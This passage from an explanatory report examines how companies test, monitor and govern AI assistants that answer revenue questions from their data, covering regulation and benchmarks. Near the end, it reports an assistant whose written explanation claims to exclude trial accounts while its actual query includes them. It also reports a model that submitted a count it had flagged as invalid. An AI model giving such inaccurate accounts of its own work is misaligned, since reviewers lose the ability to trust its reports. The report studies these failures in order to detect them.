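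Employees who find the approved assistant too limited may turn to another one. In the survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. In BlackFog's survey, reported in Digitalisation World's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*, 63% thought it acceptable to use unapproved tools if the company offered no approved option. These are opinions, and neither survey followed employees before and after a restriction, so it is unknown how much restrictions push employees to other tools. If the effect is large, employees whose company blocks its assistant from reading contracts may upload them to personal chatbot accounts, where the company's permissions and DLP rules may not apply.

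## The case for human review and formal assurance

The DLP rule that failed in January 2026 was very simple, yet a coding error broke it. Auditors, regulators and risk managers expect that any control can fail. In their view, stronger models, fixed definitions and access limits reduce bad answers but don't eliminate them. A company therefore has to know where it uses these systems, test them, and name someone who is responsible for the results.

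American bank regulators reason this way about the statistical models that banks use to approve loans and detect fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, warns that "even with sound modeling practices and rigorous validation, material model risk can remain". Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. It can be high even when the output is accurate, because people may use the output for the wrong purpose. Suppose the garage manager gets the correct service revenue, 300, and uses it to decide how many mechanics to employ. The figure leaves out warranty work, which also takes mechanics' time. The SQL is correct, so checking it cannot catch this mistake.

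### Inventory and ranking

A single garage needs little of what follows. But suppose it has grown into a chain of 40 workshops, whose managers ask an AI assistant roughly 200 revenue questions a week.

The chain first needs an inventory, a list of the AI systems it uses and what each is for. One guide to its contents comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. In November 2026 it issued a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI, under the title *Super Intelligence* (2026). A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists what a bank may write down about each system, including its purpose, its users, the data it may reach, and the circumstances in which a person should review its work or suspend it. The chain's entry might read:

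| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers questions about service revenue, order counts and average orders |
| Not for | Tax returns, or assessing individual mechanics |
| Users | Workshop managers and the finance department |
| Data | Order tables, read-only; no payroll |
| Version | Name and date of the model, the instructions and the definitions |
| Owner | Finance director |
| Suspend if | A released query lacks a required filter, or a user sees another workshop's data |

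An inventory compiled from purchase records will miss the chatbots that employees use without approval, so the chain would also have to ask its staff.

It then ranks the uses by consequence. The OCC (2026) suggests considering the possible harm, the authority given to the system and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may therefore rank above an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

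Ranking each use of the assistant makes more sense for the chain than giving the assistant a single rank. A wrong answer does little harm if a manager is just curious about last week's revenue. If the same figure determines the mechanics' bonuses, or goes to a lender as evidence that the chain can repay a loan, an error costs money and may be hard to reverse. The chain could let managers see low-ranked answers at once and require someone in finance to approve the rest. But the assistant receives the same question in either case, with no information about how the manager will use the answer. The approval rule therefore has to apply where the figure is used, so payroll should refuse a revenue figure that finance hasn't approved.

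### How many test questions are enough

Before release, the chain tests the assistant on a random sample of the questions managers ask, and someone in finance works out the right answer to each. If the test finds no errors, people tend to read too much into that result.

Let p be the assistant's true error rate. If the questions are independent, the chance of getting n of them right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

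$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 50 answers without an error, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 6%. To claim a rate under 1%, the chain needs about 300 answers without an error. Even then, at 200 questions a week, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly two wrong answers a week, or about 100 a year.

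Under the rule, even a perfect score can be compatible with a substantial error rate. Pillai's GROUND answered all 40 questions about vehicle-safety complaints correctly, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 7%. Muller-Molina's 220 correct answers out of 220 would lower that bound to 1.4% if they were independent, but they came from only 11 different questions, and repeated runs of one question tend to succeed or fail together. Counted as 11 independent questions, the same result is compatible with an error rate of up to 24%.

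A test that turns up errors needs more questions to support the same claim:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Questions needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 775 |

If a team finds one error in 300 test questions and corrects the definition behind it, it needs new questions to support a new claim about reliability. The team already knew the failed question when it made the correction, so a clean result on the same 300 is weak evidence about questions nobody has tried yet. Rerunning the old questions is still useful for checking that the correction didn't break anything else.

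The bound also applies only to the mix of questions in the test. If 30 of the 300 questions concern warranty work and all 30 are answered correctly, the bound for warranty questions alone is about 10%. A chain that cares most about bonus calculations should write a separate, larger set of questions about them.

If finance needs 20 minutes to establish the right answer to each question, 300 questions take 100 hours. That is a lot of time for a chain of workshops, and a good reason to rank the uses first. For questions from low-ranked uses, the chain might settle for 60 answers with no errors and an upper bound of 5% on the error rate.

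### Sign-off

Someone then has to decide whether the result is good enough. The bank regulators want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to force a change. The engineer who built the assistant meets only the first condition. At the chain, the engineer could present the results, a senior accountant could look for faults in them, and the finance director could sign off.

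The document they sign can be short. It might approve the assistant for low-ranked questions from workshop managers because it answered 300 test questions without an error. It might exclude questions about parts in stock because nobody tested them. It should name the exact version of the model and the definitions.

According to the Federal Reserve, a model should generally be validated before it is first used, but an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. In that case, sound practice is to tell users about the model's limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The chain could, for instance, release the assistant only to the finance department for a month.

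### Why a change reopens the question

The 3/n bound applies to the combination of model, instructions, company definitions and tables in use on the day of the test. If the supplier replaces the model, the 300 clean answers no longer establish that bound for the system the chain is using.

Retesting after a change of model takes fairly little work, because the questions and right answers already exist. Software can run both versions and list every question on which they differ. This list matters more than the total score. If the new model fixes five old errors but makes five new ones, the score stays the same, but managers who have learned to trust the answers to those five questions now receive wrong figures.

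A change in the data is harder to catch. If the workshops introduce the "reopened" status for jobs that come back, finance's reference query and the assistant's query still count only closed orders. Both leave out the reopened jobs, so their totals agree and the test passes. Only someone who knows why the workshops added the status can decide whether those jobs belong in revenue. The chain therefore needs a rule that whoever adds a status or a column tells the owner of the affected metric.

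The Federal Reserve recommends considering further analysis before using a model beyond its original application. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC framework, banks should consider reassessing a model's use after any material change and adjusting how often they run checks when suppliers update their models continuously.

### Review, logs and monitoring

Once the assistant is running, people can supervise it in two ways. Under "human-in-the-loop" control, a person approves an answer before anyone uses it. Under "human-on-the-loop" control, a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

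Having a person approve every answer is rarely practical. Reviewing 200 answers a week at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, more than one full-time job, and managers would wait for figures that the assistant produced in seconds. If only ten questions a week are high-ranked, reviewing just those answers would take two and a half hours. Review helps only if reviewers notice wrong answers, which depends on what they can see and how carefully they look.

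The reviewer and everyone after them rely on the log. A useful record of one answer contains:

- the question, the user and the time
- the versions of the model and the definitions
- the SQL, the result and any warnings
- the reviewer's name and decision, if there was a review

The log has to store the result itself. Orders change status every day, so the same query may return a different figure next week, and nobody could then reconstruct what the manager saw. But stored answers are a new collection of sensitive data, so a manager who can't open another workshop's accounts shouldn't be able to read them in the log.

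Monitoring checks whether the assistant is still as good as it was at sign-off. A small test is enough to detect a fall as large as the one at Anthropic, from about 95% to about 65%. Suppose that every Monday, software asks the assistant 20 questions drawn at random from a stock of test questions, and alerts the owner if four or more answers are wrong. At 95% accuracy, the owner gets a false alert in 1.6% of weeks, or less than once a year. At 65%, the owner gets an alert in about 96% of weeks. The test is poor at detecting gradual decline. If accuracy slips to 90%, the owner gets an alert in only 13% of weeks.

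The chain can also compare the assistant's monthly total with the accounts that finance closes each month. Bank regulators call this kind of comparison outcomes analysis. The chain can do it even when the supplier won't reveal how its model works, and it can expose an outdated definition that the assistant and the test questions share.

### Incidents and audit

Suppose the month-end comparison shows that the assistant's figure is 4% below the accounts, and the cause is the reopened jobs. The owner suspends revenue answers and searches the log for every answer that has used the old filter since the workshops introduced the new status. The search produces a list of managers to contact and decisions to check, such as two bonus payments. Finance decides whether reopened jobs count, an engineer changes the definition, and questions about reopened jobs join the test set. The incident report records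 all of this, with dates. Without the log, the chain could correct the definition but not identify who had acted on the wrong figures.

Audit comes last. According to the Federal Reserve, internal auditors generally judge whether the company's practices are rigorous and whether people follow them, rather than repeating the validation. An auditor at the chain might pick 25 high-ranked answers from the log and check that each has a recorded approval, then compare the model version in the log with the one the finance director signed for. If the supplier replaced the model in September and the last test dates from June, assurance has failed, even if every answer since then was correct.

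### What companies have published

Xu and colleagues describe how OpenAI tests its data agent on a set of questions about metrics that matter to the company, each paired with a query that a person wrote. Software runs the agent's query and compares its result, as well as its SQL, with the handwritten version, because two different queries can both be correct. A grading model then gives a score and an explanation. The team runs these tests continuously during development to catch answers that have become worse.

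This design works well for detecting the effects of a change. It is less suited to estimating how often employees get wrong answers, because the team chose the questions for their importance instead of sampling them from daily use. The 3/n rule therefore does not apply, although a clean run is still reassuring about the metrics it covers.

Anthropic's practice of updating its notes together with the code would probably have prevented the incident above. Under that practice, the engineer who added "reopened" to the order table would also have had to revise the definition of revenue to finish the job.

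The OCC discloses in a footnote to its framework that AI helped prepare the text and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" it. This review provides a small amount of assurance, but the footnote doesn't name the reviewer, so it doesn't identify who is accountable for the result.

### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The Generative AI Profile (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary catalogue of risks and suggested actions. Its twelve risks include "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, as well as leaks of personal data and excessive trust in AI output. For a company that deploys an assistant, the suggested actions cover most of the steps above, including an inventory, tests before release, checks on cited sources, monitoring and a plan for incidents. NIST also advises against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, so trying a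 dozen questions isn't enough to show that an assistant is ready. But each company chooses which actions suit it, and NIST doesn't inspect the result.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To comply, a company must set an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, select controls, and justify the ones it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior management review the findings, and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that the company does these things.

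The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of the assistant's answers. If the chain decides that a 5% error rate is acceptable, records its reasons and tests against that limit, it could earn the certificate even though its assistant gets one revenue question in 20 wrong. A customer or lender who sees the certificate should still ask for the test results.

### The EU AI Act after July 2026

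The EU AI Act is binding law, but it has little effect on an assistant that only answers revenue questions. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, in areas that the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Questions about service revenue don't normally fall under any of these.

If a system is high-risk, the company that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, has the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer must:

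- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it
- report serious incidents immediately
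- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work

These duties closely resemble the steps of an ordinary assurance process, but most companies don't have to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the starting date for the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess compliance.

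Under the amended Act, most high-risk systems in use before the new dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. This is a weak point for assurance, because a system can deteriorate while its design stays the same, as Anthropic's agent did.

The chain could also make its assistant high-risk unintentionally if a manager uses it to rank mechanics for promotion or dismissal, because that is an employment use. A company that repurposes an ordinary system this way can legally become its provider, with more duties than a deployer has. The original supplier must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The inventory's rule against assessing individual mechanics therefore also serves a legal purpose.

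Every company that deploys AI must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, according to their knowledge and how they use the system. Before the July amendment, companies had to ensure sufficient literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level. For the chain, a reasonable measure would be a short course to teach managers to read the list of filters under an answer.

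### American bank rules after SR 11-7

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC developed together in 2011, was the main American guidance on model risk for 15 years. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced it, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the OCC's version.

The new guidance is milder. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk.

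The guidance also leaves out generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's text-to-SQL assistant may fall outside it for two reasons. Its language model is generative, and the SQL it writes is mostly simple arithmetic, such as sums and counts, which the agencies' definition of a model excludes.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell argues that generative AI remains subject to the general expectations for managing risk at banks, though some bankers might take its omission from the guidance as permission to do nothing. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, suggests that the agencies left the technology out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework. The guidance supports both views, since the agencies tell banks in a footnote to let their existing risk management determine the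 controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The footnote gives no detail about how to test such a tool.

Regulators have been filling in that detail since. According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June. The agencies also plan a formal request for information on banks' use of generative AI, but The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request creates no new rules. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

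The OCC's November framework goes furthest on generative AI. Its name is misleading because, following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework has 16 components, from permitted use to internal audit, and examiners may apply them more strictly where a failure would do more harm. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a wrong revenue figure in a credit decision is a credit risk, and the people who already manage credit risk have to deal with it.

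Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks, and much of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. An examiner can ask a bank how it tested its assistant, but the framework doesn't require any particular test. The bank must still meet its other legal obligations, including reporting accurate figures, whether an analyst or an assistant wrote the query.

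## Do test scores predict accuracy on a company's own data?

The argument for relying on stronger models depends heavily on public test scores, such as the rise on Spider 2.0-Snow from 24% to 97%. A finance director could reasonably expect 97 right answers to every 100 questions about the company's own orders only if the test's reference answers were right and its questions resembled the ones employees ask, and both assumptions are doubtful.

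### Errors in the answer keys

People write the reference queries for these tests, and they misread tables much as models do. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) checked two of the most widely used tests and found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 examples (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow. Outsiders cannot check the other 426 Spider 2.0-Snow questions because their reference queries are secret.

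One Spider question asks for the weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. The reference query passes the latitude first to a function that takes the longitude first, so it looks up a place in north-western Ukraine. A model would have to make the same mistake to earn the mark.

An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 flagged suspicious examples for the audit, and two researchers checked each flag separately. They also counted ambiguous questions as errors. For example, seven Spider questions lack an instruction to remove quotation marks, but only answers without them count as correct. The share of reference queries that return a wrong result is therefore probably lower than 62.8%.

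To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected the 48 that needed it, and re-ran 16 openly available agents, all from August 2025 or earlier. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The rank correlation between the old and corrected rankings was 0.32, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. With only 16 agents, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

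CHESS had originally answered many of these questions correctly. For 12 of its gains, only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those cases CHESS's original query agreed with the correction. In five of the 12, the human annotator had forgotten to count distinct items, the same mistake the garage's model made when it counted order lines as orders.

The corrected ranking is also uncertain. On 100 questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points each way, so agents with similar scores could easily change places. But 12 of the 16 agents scored higher after the corrections, so the faulty answer key had made most of them look less accurate than they were.

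Spider's maintainers updated its reference answers on 29 October 2025, after the audit, so the 62.8% applies to an older answer key. The update may partly explain how a system scored 96.7% in March 2026, since even a system that answered every question correctly would probably not have matched the old key that closely. Another possible explanation is that developers learned which conventions earn marks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare models trained towards a test with a student coached for the SAT. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and reviews other organisations' tests. In October 2026 it rated one test as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

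Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key may use data that is familiar to the model. Tomitsuka and colleagues point out that two-thirds of Spider 2.0-Snow's questions use public datasets, and another quarter use sample databases. Tutorials and textbooks describe many of these tables, so a model may have learned about them in training, which it would not have done with a garage's order lines.

### Questions from one company's logs

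*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from questions that employees of a real company had asked its systems. Its 1,066 questions cover treasury, finance, human resources and two other subjects, and 96% of them require business knowledge that neither the question nor the schema contains. Experts wrote the reference queries and short notes on the rules each question depends on. They also prepared longer documents, of roughly 3,000 words, that combine those rules with other business material.

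The best system was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers also gave 212 of the questions to human experts.

| Solver | Questions | Question and schema (%) | With long document (%) | With short notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single attempt | 1,066 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1,066 | 6.8 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 212 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 20.3 |
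| Human experts | 212 | 33.5 | 46.2 | 84.0 |

The 15.9% is less damning in light of the last row, which shows that experts with the long document matched the reference answer on only 98 of 212 questions. These experts know SQL and the subject, so the question or the document must be responsible for many of the failures. They probably had the relevant rules in front of them, since the documents were based on the notes. Their score rose by 38 points when they had the short notes, which identified the rules the reference query applied.

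So Claude Code's score with documents should be compared with the experts' 46%, not 100%. It got about a third as many right as the experts did. With the short notes, it got only about a quarter as many, which is stronger evidence against the model because the experts had shown that the notes were usually sufficient.

This also matters to a company that tests its own assistant. If two of its analysts, working separately, would agree on only half the answers, marking the assistant against one analyst's work shows only how often it agrees with that analyst. The company should find out how often its analysts agree before it sets a target for the assistant.

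The finance questions, a third of the test, are hard to interpret. All eight systems that Liao and colleagues tested scored 0.0% on them with the long documents, and the short notes made almost no difference. A score of zero for every system suggests a fault in the set-up, but the experts could answer many of these questions. If finance made up a third of the experts' 212 questions, they must have answered at least half of the finance questions correctly with the notes. Liao and colleagues attribute the systems' low scores to the long chains of calculation that finance questions need. Without the finance questions, Claude Code would score about 24% with the documents and 32% with the notes.

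Most of the other failures look familiar. The researchers sorted 982 wrong answers from another model, Qwen 3.6 Max, by their main fault. Wrong or missing filters, the fault behind the garage's 500, caused 54.6% of them, and the wrong period, unit or level of detail caused another 14.4%.

EntSQL resembles a company's own data more closely than Spider or BIRD does, but it covers only one company. Liao and colleagues also kept the complex questions from the logs and dropped simpler ones, so its scores don't estimate how often an assistant gets everyday questions wrong. The models tested are also dated, because Anthropic has released Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 since Sonnet 4.6.

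### Simulated companies

Simulating a company, as Google did with SynthCorp, avoids disputes over the answer key. Three more tests of this kind appeared in the autumn of 2026.

Tomitsuka and colleagues, at the analytics company TextQL, simulated a food-delivery business in New York. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, generated a small financial-technology firm and put its records into imitations of Salesforce (sales), Zendesk (customer support) and Gong (recorded calls). Liu, Luo and colleagues (2027), in *OfficePrism*, wrote office requests in Chinese for an organisation of 75 employees.

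| Test | Size | Systems tested | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomitsuka and colleagues | 210 tasks on 235 tables | 14 models | Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% solved |
| Gruenbaum and colleagues | 33 questions, three runs each | 9 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.8% right |
| Liu and colleagues | 420 requests | 124 combinations of model and software | Kimi K3 | 76.4% passed |

The scores vary so much mainly because the tasks differ. In the food-delivery test, 178 of the 210 tasks require the agent to publish a dashboard, make a forecast, divide a budget or take action on accounts, such as banning fraudsters. A task counts as solved only if it earns at least 95 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 90 points on the finance tasks but 35 on the forecasts. The finance score is more relevant to a company that only wants to know last month's revenue.

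One task asked how many location reports couriers' phones had sent each month. The app reports every half hour while a courier is idle, but the data warehouse keeps only hourly records. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got all 12 monthly totals wrong. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but still submitted the count.

Many other errors were silent. Of the dashboard tables that had the required structure, 66.9% earned no marks for their values.

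Scores depended heavily on the business context in the prompt. In one group of tasks, the agent had to decide where to cut couriers' bonuses. The average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7 when the prompt explained what the bonuses were for and mentioned that the company had withheld some of them at random. This 43-point gain is larger than Opus 5.5's overall lead over 11 of the other 13 models. Scores also depended on how long the model was set to reason. Opus averaged about 33 points at low effort and 59.5 at the highest, so a buyer who sees the higher score but deploys the cheaper, low-effort setting may get much worse results.

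Newer models do better on the food-delivery test, where Claude Sonnet 5 solved 9.5% of the tasks and Sonnet 5.5 solved 28.6%. Sonnet 4.6, which led on EntSQL, is older than both, so current models would very likely score higher on EntSQL. The food-delivery results are also slightly out of date, because they don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took both this test and SynthCorp, which allows a rough check on whether scores carry over. Opus did better on both, but its best result was 89% on SynthCorp, compared with 35% of tasks solved on this test. DeepSeek's results were 78% and 18%. These scores are too far apart to estimate how often either model would be right at a third company.

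A real warehouse could be harder or easier than the simulated one. The simulation has no abandoned tables or conflicting figures, which three consultants with long experience of such systems called the biggest difference from their customers' data. But real companies often have definitions and colleagues to consult, which the simulation lacks. Tomitsuka and colleagues say that their test compares agents and does not estimate performance on a real company's warehouse.

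### How the tools and the scoring affect the result

The software around the model can matter as much as the choice of model. Liu and colleagues ran the same ten models, all from Chinese developers, in five agent programs. One request was to find the head of the design department, look up that person's main email account and switch on an out-of-office message. A run passed if both the reply and the final state of the records were right.

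With the tools presented in the same way, Qwen 3.6 Plus passed between 53.6% and 69.0% of the requests, depending on the program. The typical difference between a model's best and worst program was 8.6 points. Changing how the agent found its tools also reordered the models. Within each program, the rank correlation between the two arrangements ranged from 0.64 to 0.91, even with the same models and requests. Rankings should carry over even less reliably to a company with different data and questions.

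The absolute scores deserve less weight because Liu and colleagues tested each combination only once and chose 120 of the 420 requests partly based on results from pilot runs.

The results of Gruenbaum and colleagues also depend on the limits placed on tool use. Each agent could make at most 40 tool calls per question and see at most 8,000 characters of each response. The nine models averaged 92.6% on simple filtering, but none ever gave the correct median time to resolve a support ticket, and adding up the length of every recorded call was among the hardest questions for all nine. An agent paging through records may run out of tool calls before it has seen them all, whereas a single line of SQL could do either calculation in a data warehouse. A low score on these questions is a warning to a company whose assistant works through such products, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of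 text-to-SQL.

Unlike most leaderboards, this test separates wrong answers from missing ones. The table shows five of the nine models. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer, or wrongly declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 | 0 | 23 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 17 | 13 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 1 | 31 | 66 |
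| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67 | 4 | 28 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 0 | 33 | 66 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second by accuracy but fifth, behind its predecessor, when a point is deducted for each wrong answer. The second ranking is more useful to a company worried about silent errors, though neither is precise. Only three of the 36 comparisons between pairs of models showed a difference too large to attribute to chance, and all three involved the weakest model, GPT-5.4 Mini. Opus 4.8 gave no wrong answers in 99 runs, but if those runs are counted as 33 independent questions, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to 9%. All five models have newer successors.

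### Right once and right every time

An average score doesn't show whether an assistant always fails on the same few questions or occasionally fails on any of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured this difference by giving 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The highest of these consistency scores was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

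Most of this drop follows from simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of four right answers in a row is

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$$

If a workshop manager asks for service revenue every Monday for a year, the chance that all 52 answers are right at the same rate is about 21%.

At a real company, some errors will be random and others will recur on the same questions, and the two kinds need different remedies. An assistant with an average accuracy of 97% could have either kind. If it always fails on the same three of 100 common questions and always answers the rest correctly, finance can find those three in a test and fix the definitions behind them. If it fails at random on 3% of attempts, there is no fixed set of bad questions to find, but asking each question twice and comparing the answers will catch most of the errors.

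The Google results probably overstate the problem for revenue questions, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The tests closest to company data provide even less evidence about consistency, because the EntSQL, food-delivery and office results each come from a single run per question and setting. A company can measure consistency with little effort by asking its assistant each test question five times, in slightly different words, and counting the questions on which all five answers are right.

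### The quality of finished work

Employees also ask assistants for longer work, such as a report based on months of email. Errors multiply here too, because a reader needs every part to be right. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, built AA-Briefcase from Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Its 91 tasks imitate projects that would take several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met half the criteria.

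The 3% result is less bad than it sounds, because a model can meet most of a task's criteria and still rarely meet all of them. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model had an 85% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 only about 4% of the time. A report that meets 17 of 20 criteria may still save its reader hours, provided the reader can tell which three it misses. The result for the 31 hardest tasks is more worrying, because multiplying probabilities in this way does not explain it. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which may do better.

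Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% against the standard Epoch expects of people. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models, and none of the six tested met that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

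A buyer who relied on the index would have considered these two models interchangeable. But Epoch's October test had only 11 tasks, so a few good or bad results could account for much of the gap. Designing a chart for a research group is also very different from looking up an order total, so the comparison is more relevant to companies that want an assistant to write the monthly business review.

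Broader tests of office work have a similar limit. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them for Epoch in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The garage manager's request for "service revenue" is not well defined, and it is not self-contained either.

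### A test that would settle the question

None of these tests combines ordinary questions from a working company with checked answers and repeated runs. A company with a log of its employees' questions could run one as follows:

1. Draw questions at random from the log, including the vague and badly worded ones, and freeze a copy of the data.
2. Have two analysts answer each question separately, without seeing the assistant's answer. If they disagree, the owner of the metric decides, or records that the company has no agreed answer.
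3. Run each assistant five times on every question, with the same tools and permissions it would have in daily use.
4. Mix the analysts' first answers with the assistants', and have someone who doesn't know which is which mark each one as right, wrong or declined.
5. Repeat the exercise with new questions every few months, and whenever a supplier replaces a model.

The second step provides the human score that made EntSQL's results interpretable. The questions with no agreed answer also serve as a list of definitions that somebody still has to settle.

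Comparing two assistants takes considerable analyst time. Suppose only the first assistant is right on 10% of questions, and only the second is right on 5%. The company needs about 470 questions for an 80% chance of detecting this five-point difference in accuracy. If two analysts each spent 20 minutes per question, they would need more than 300 hours in total just to answer the questions.

One company's results would show which assistant suits that company. To find out whether public scores predict such results, several companies would need to test the same set of perhaps ten models and compare their rankings with the public ones. With ten models, the correlation between a public ranking and a company's own would have to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The companies could keep their questions and data private and publish only each model's counts of right, wrong and declined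 answers.

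## Can a reader tell from an explanation that an answer is wrong?

Even the best systems in those tests get some questions wrong, so a company that uses one depends on people or software to catch the errors. An agent has to detect a bad result before it can revise its query, a finance team has to spot an outdated definition before correcting it, and a reviewer has to tell wrong answers from right ones.

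*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey of British business leaders in which 56% said they had relied on AI for a major decision and later found that its insight was false or misleading. The survey covers all uses of AI, so it doesn't show how many of these insights came from company data.

Suppliers often respond by adding explanations to their answers. Whether these help depends on the kind of explanation and on who reads it.

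### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the garage manager asks for last month's service revenue and the assistant answers 500, when the right figure is 300. Four different things could count as an explanation of the 500.

| Explanation | What it could reveal about the 500 | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The query and the definitions behind it | The total includes warranty work and open orders | People who read SQL, or anyone if the software lists the filters in plain words |
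| Citations to source passages | A finance memo counts only closed retail orders, if the search found that memo | Anyone who opens the link and reads the passage |
| The model's own account of its reasoning | Which rule the model describes itself as applying | Anyone, but the text alone can't confirm the account |
| Technical analysis of the model's inner workings | Possibly whether the model relied on the supplied text or on its training | Researchers with access to the model's parameters |

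A faithful explanation matches how the system actually produced the answer. The query is faithful because the database ran exactly that text. Lineage, a record of where a table's data came from and what software did to it, is similarly exact and could show that one night's orders never loaded. A faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong answer. A reader can tell from the query that 500 is the sum of all four rows, but not whether that sum is service revenue.

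The model's explanation may not match what it did. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an assistant whose explanation lists trial accounts as excluded, although the query it ran includes them. The garage's assistant could likewise write "based on closed retail orders" above a query with no filters.

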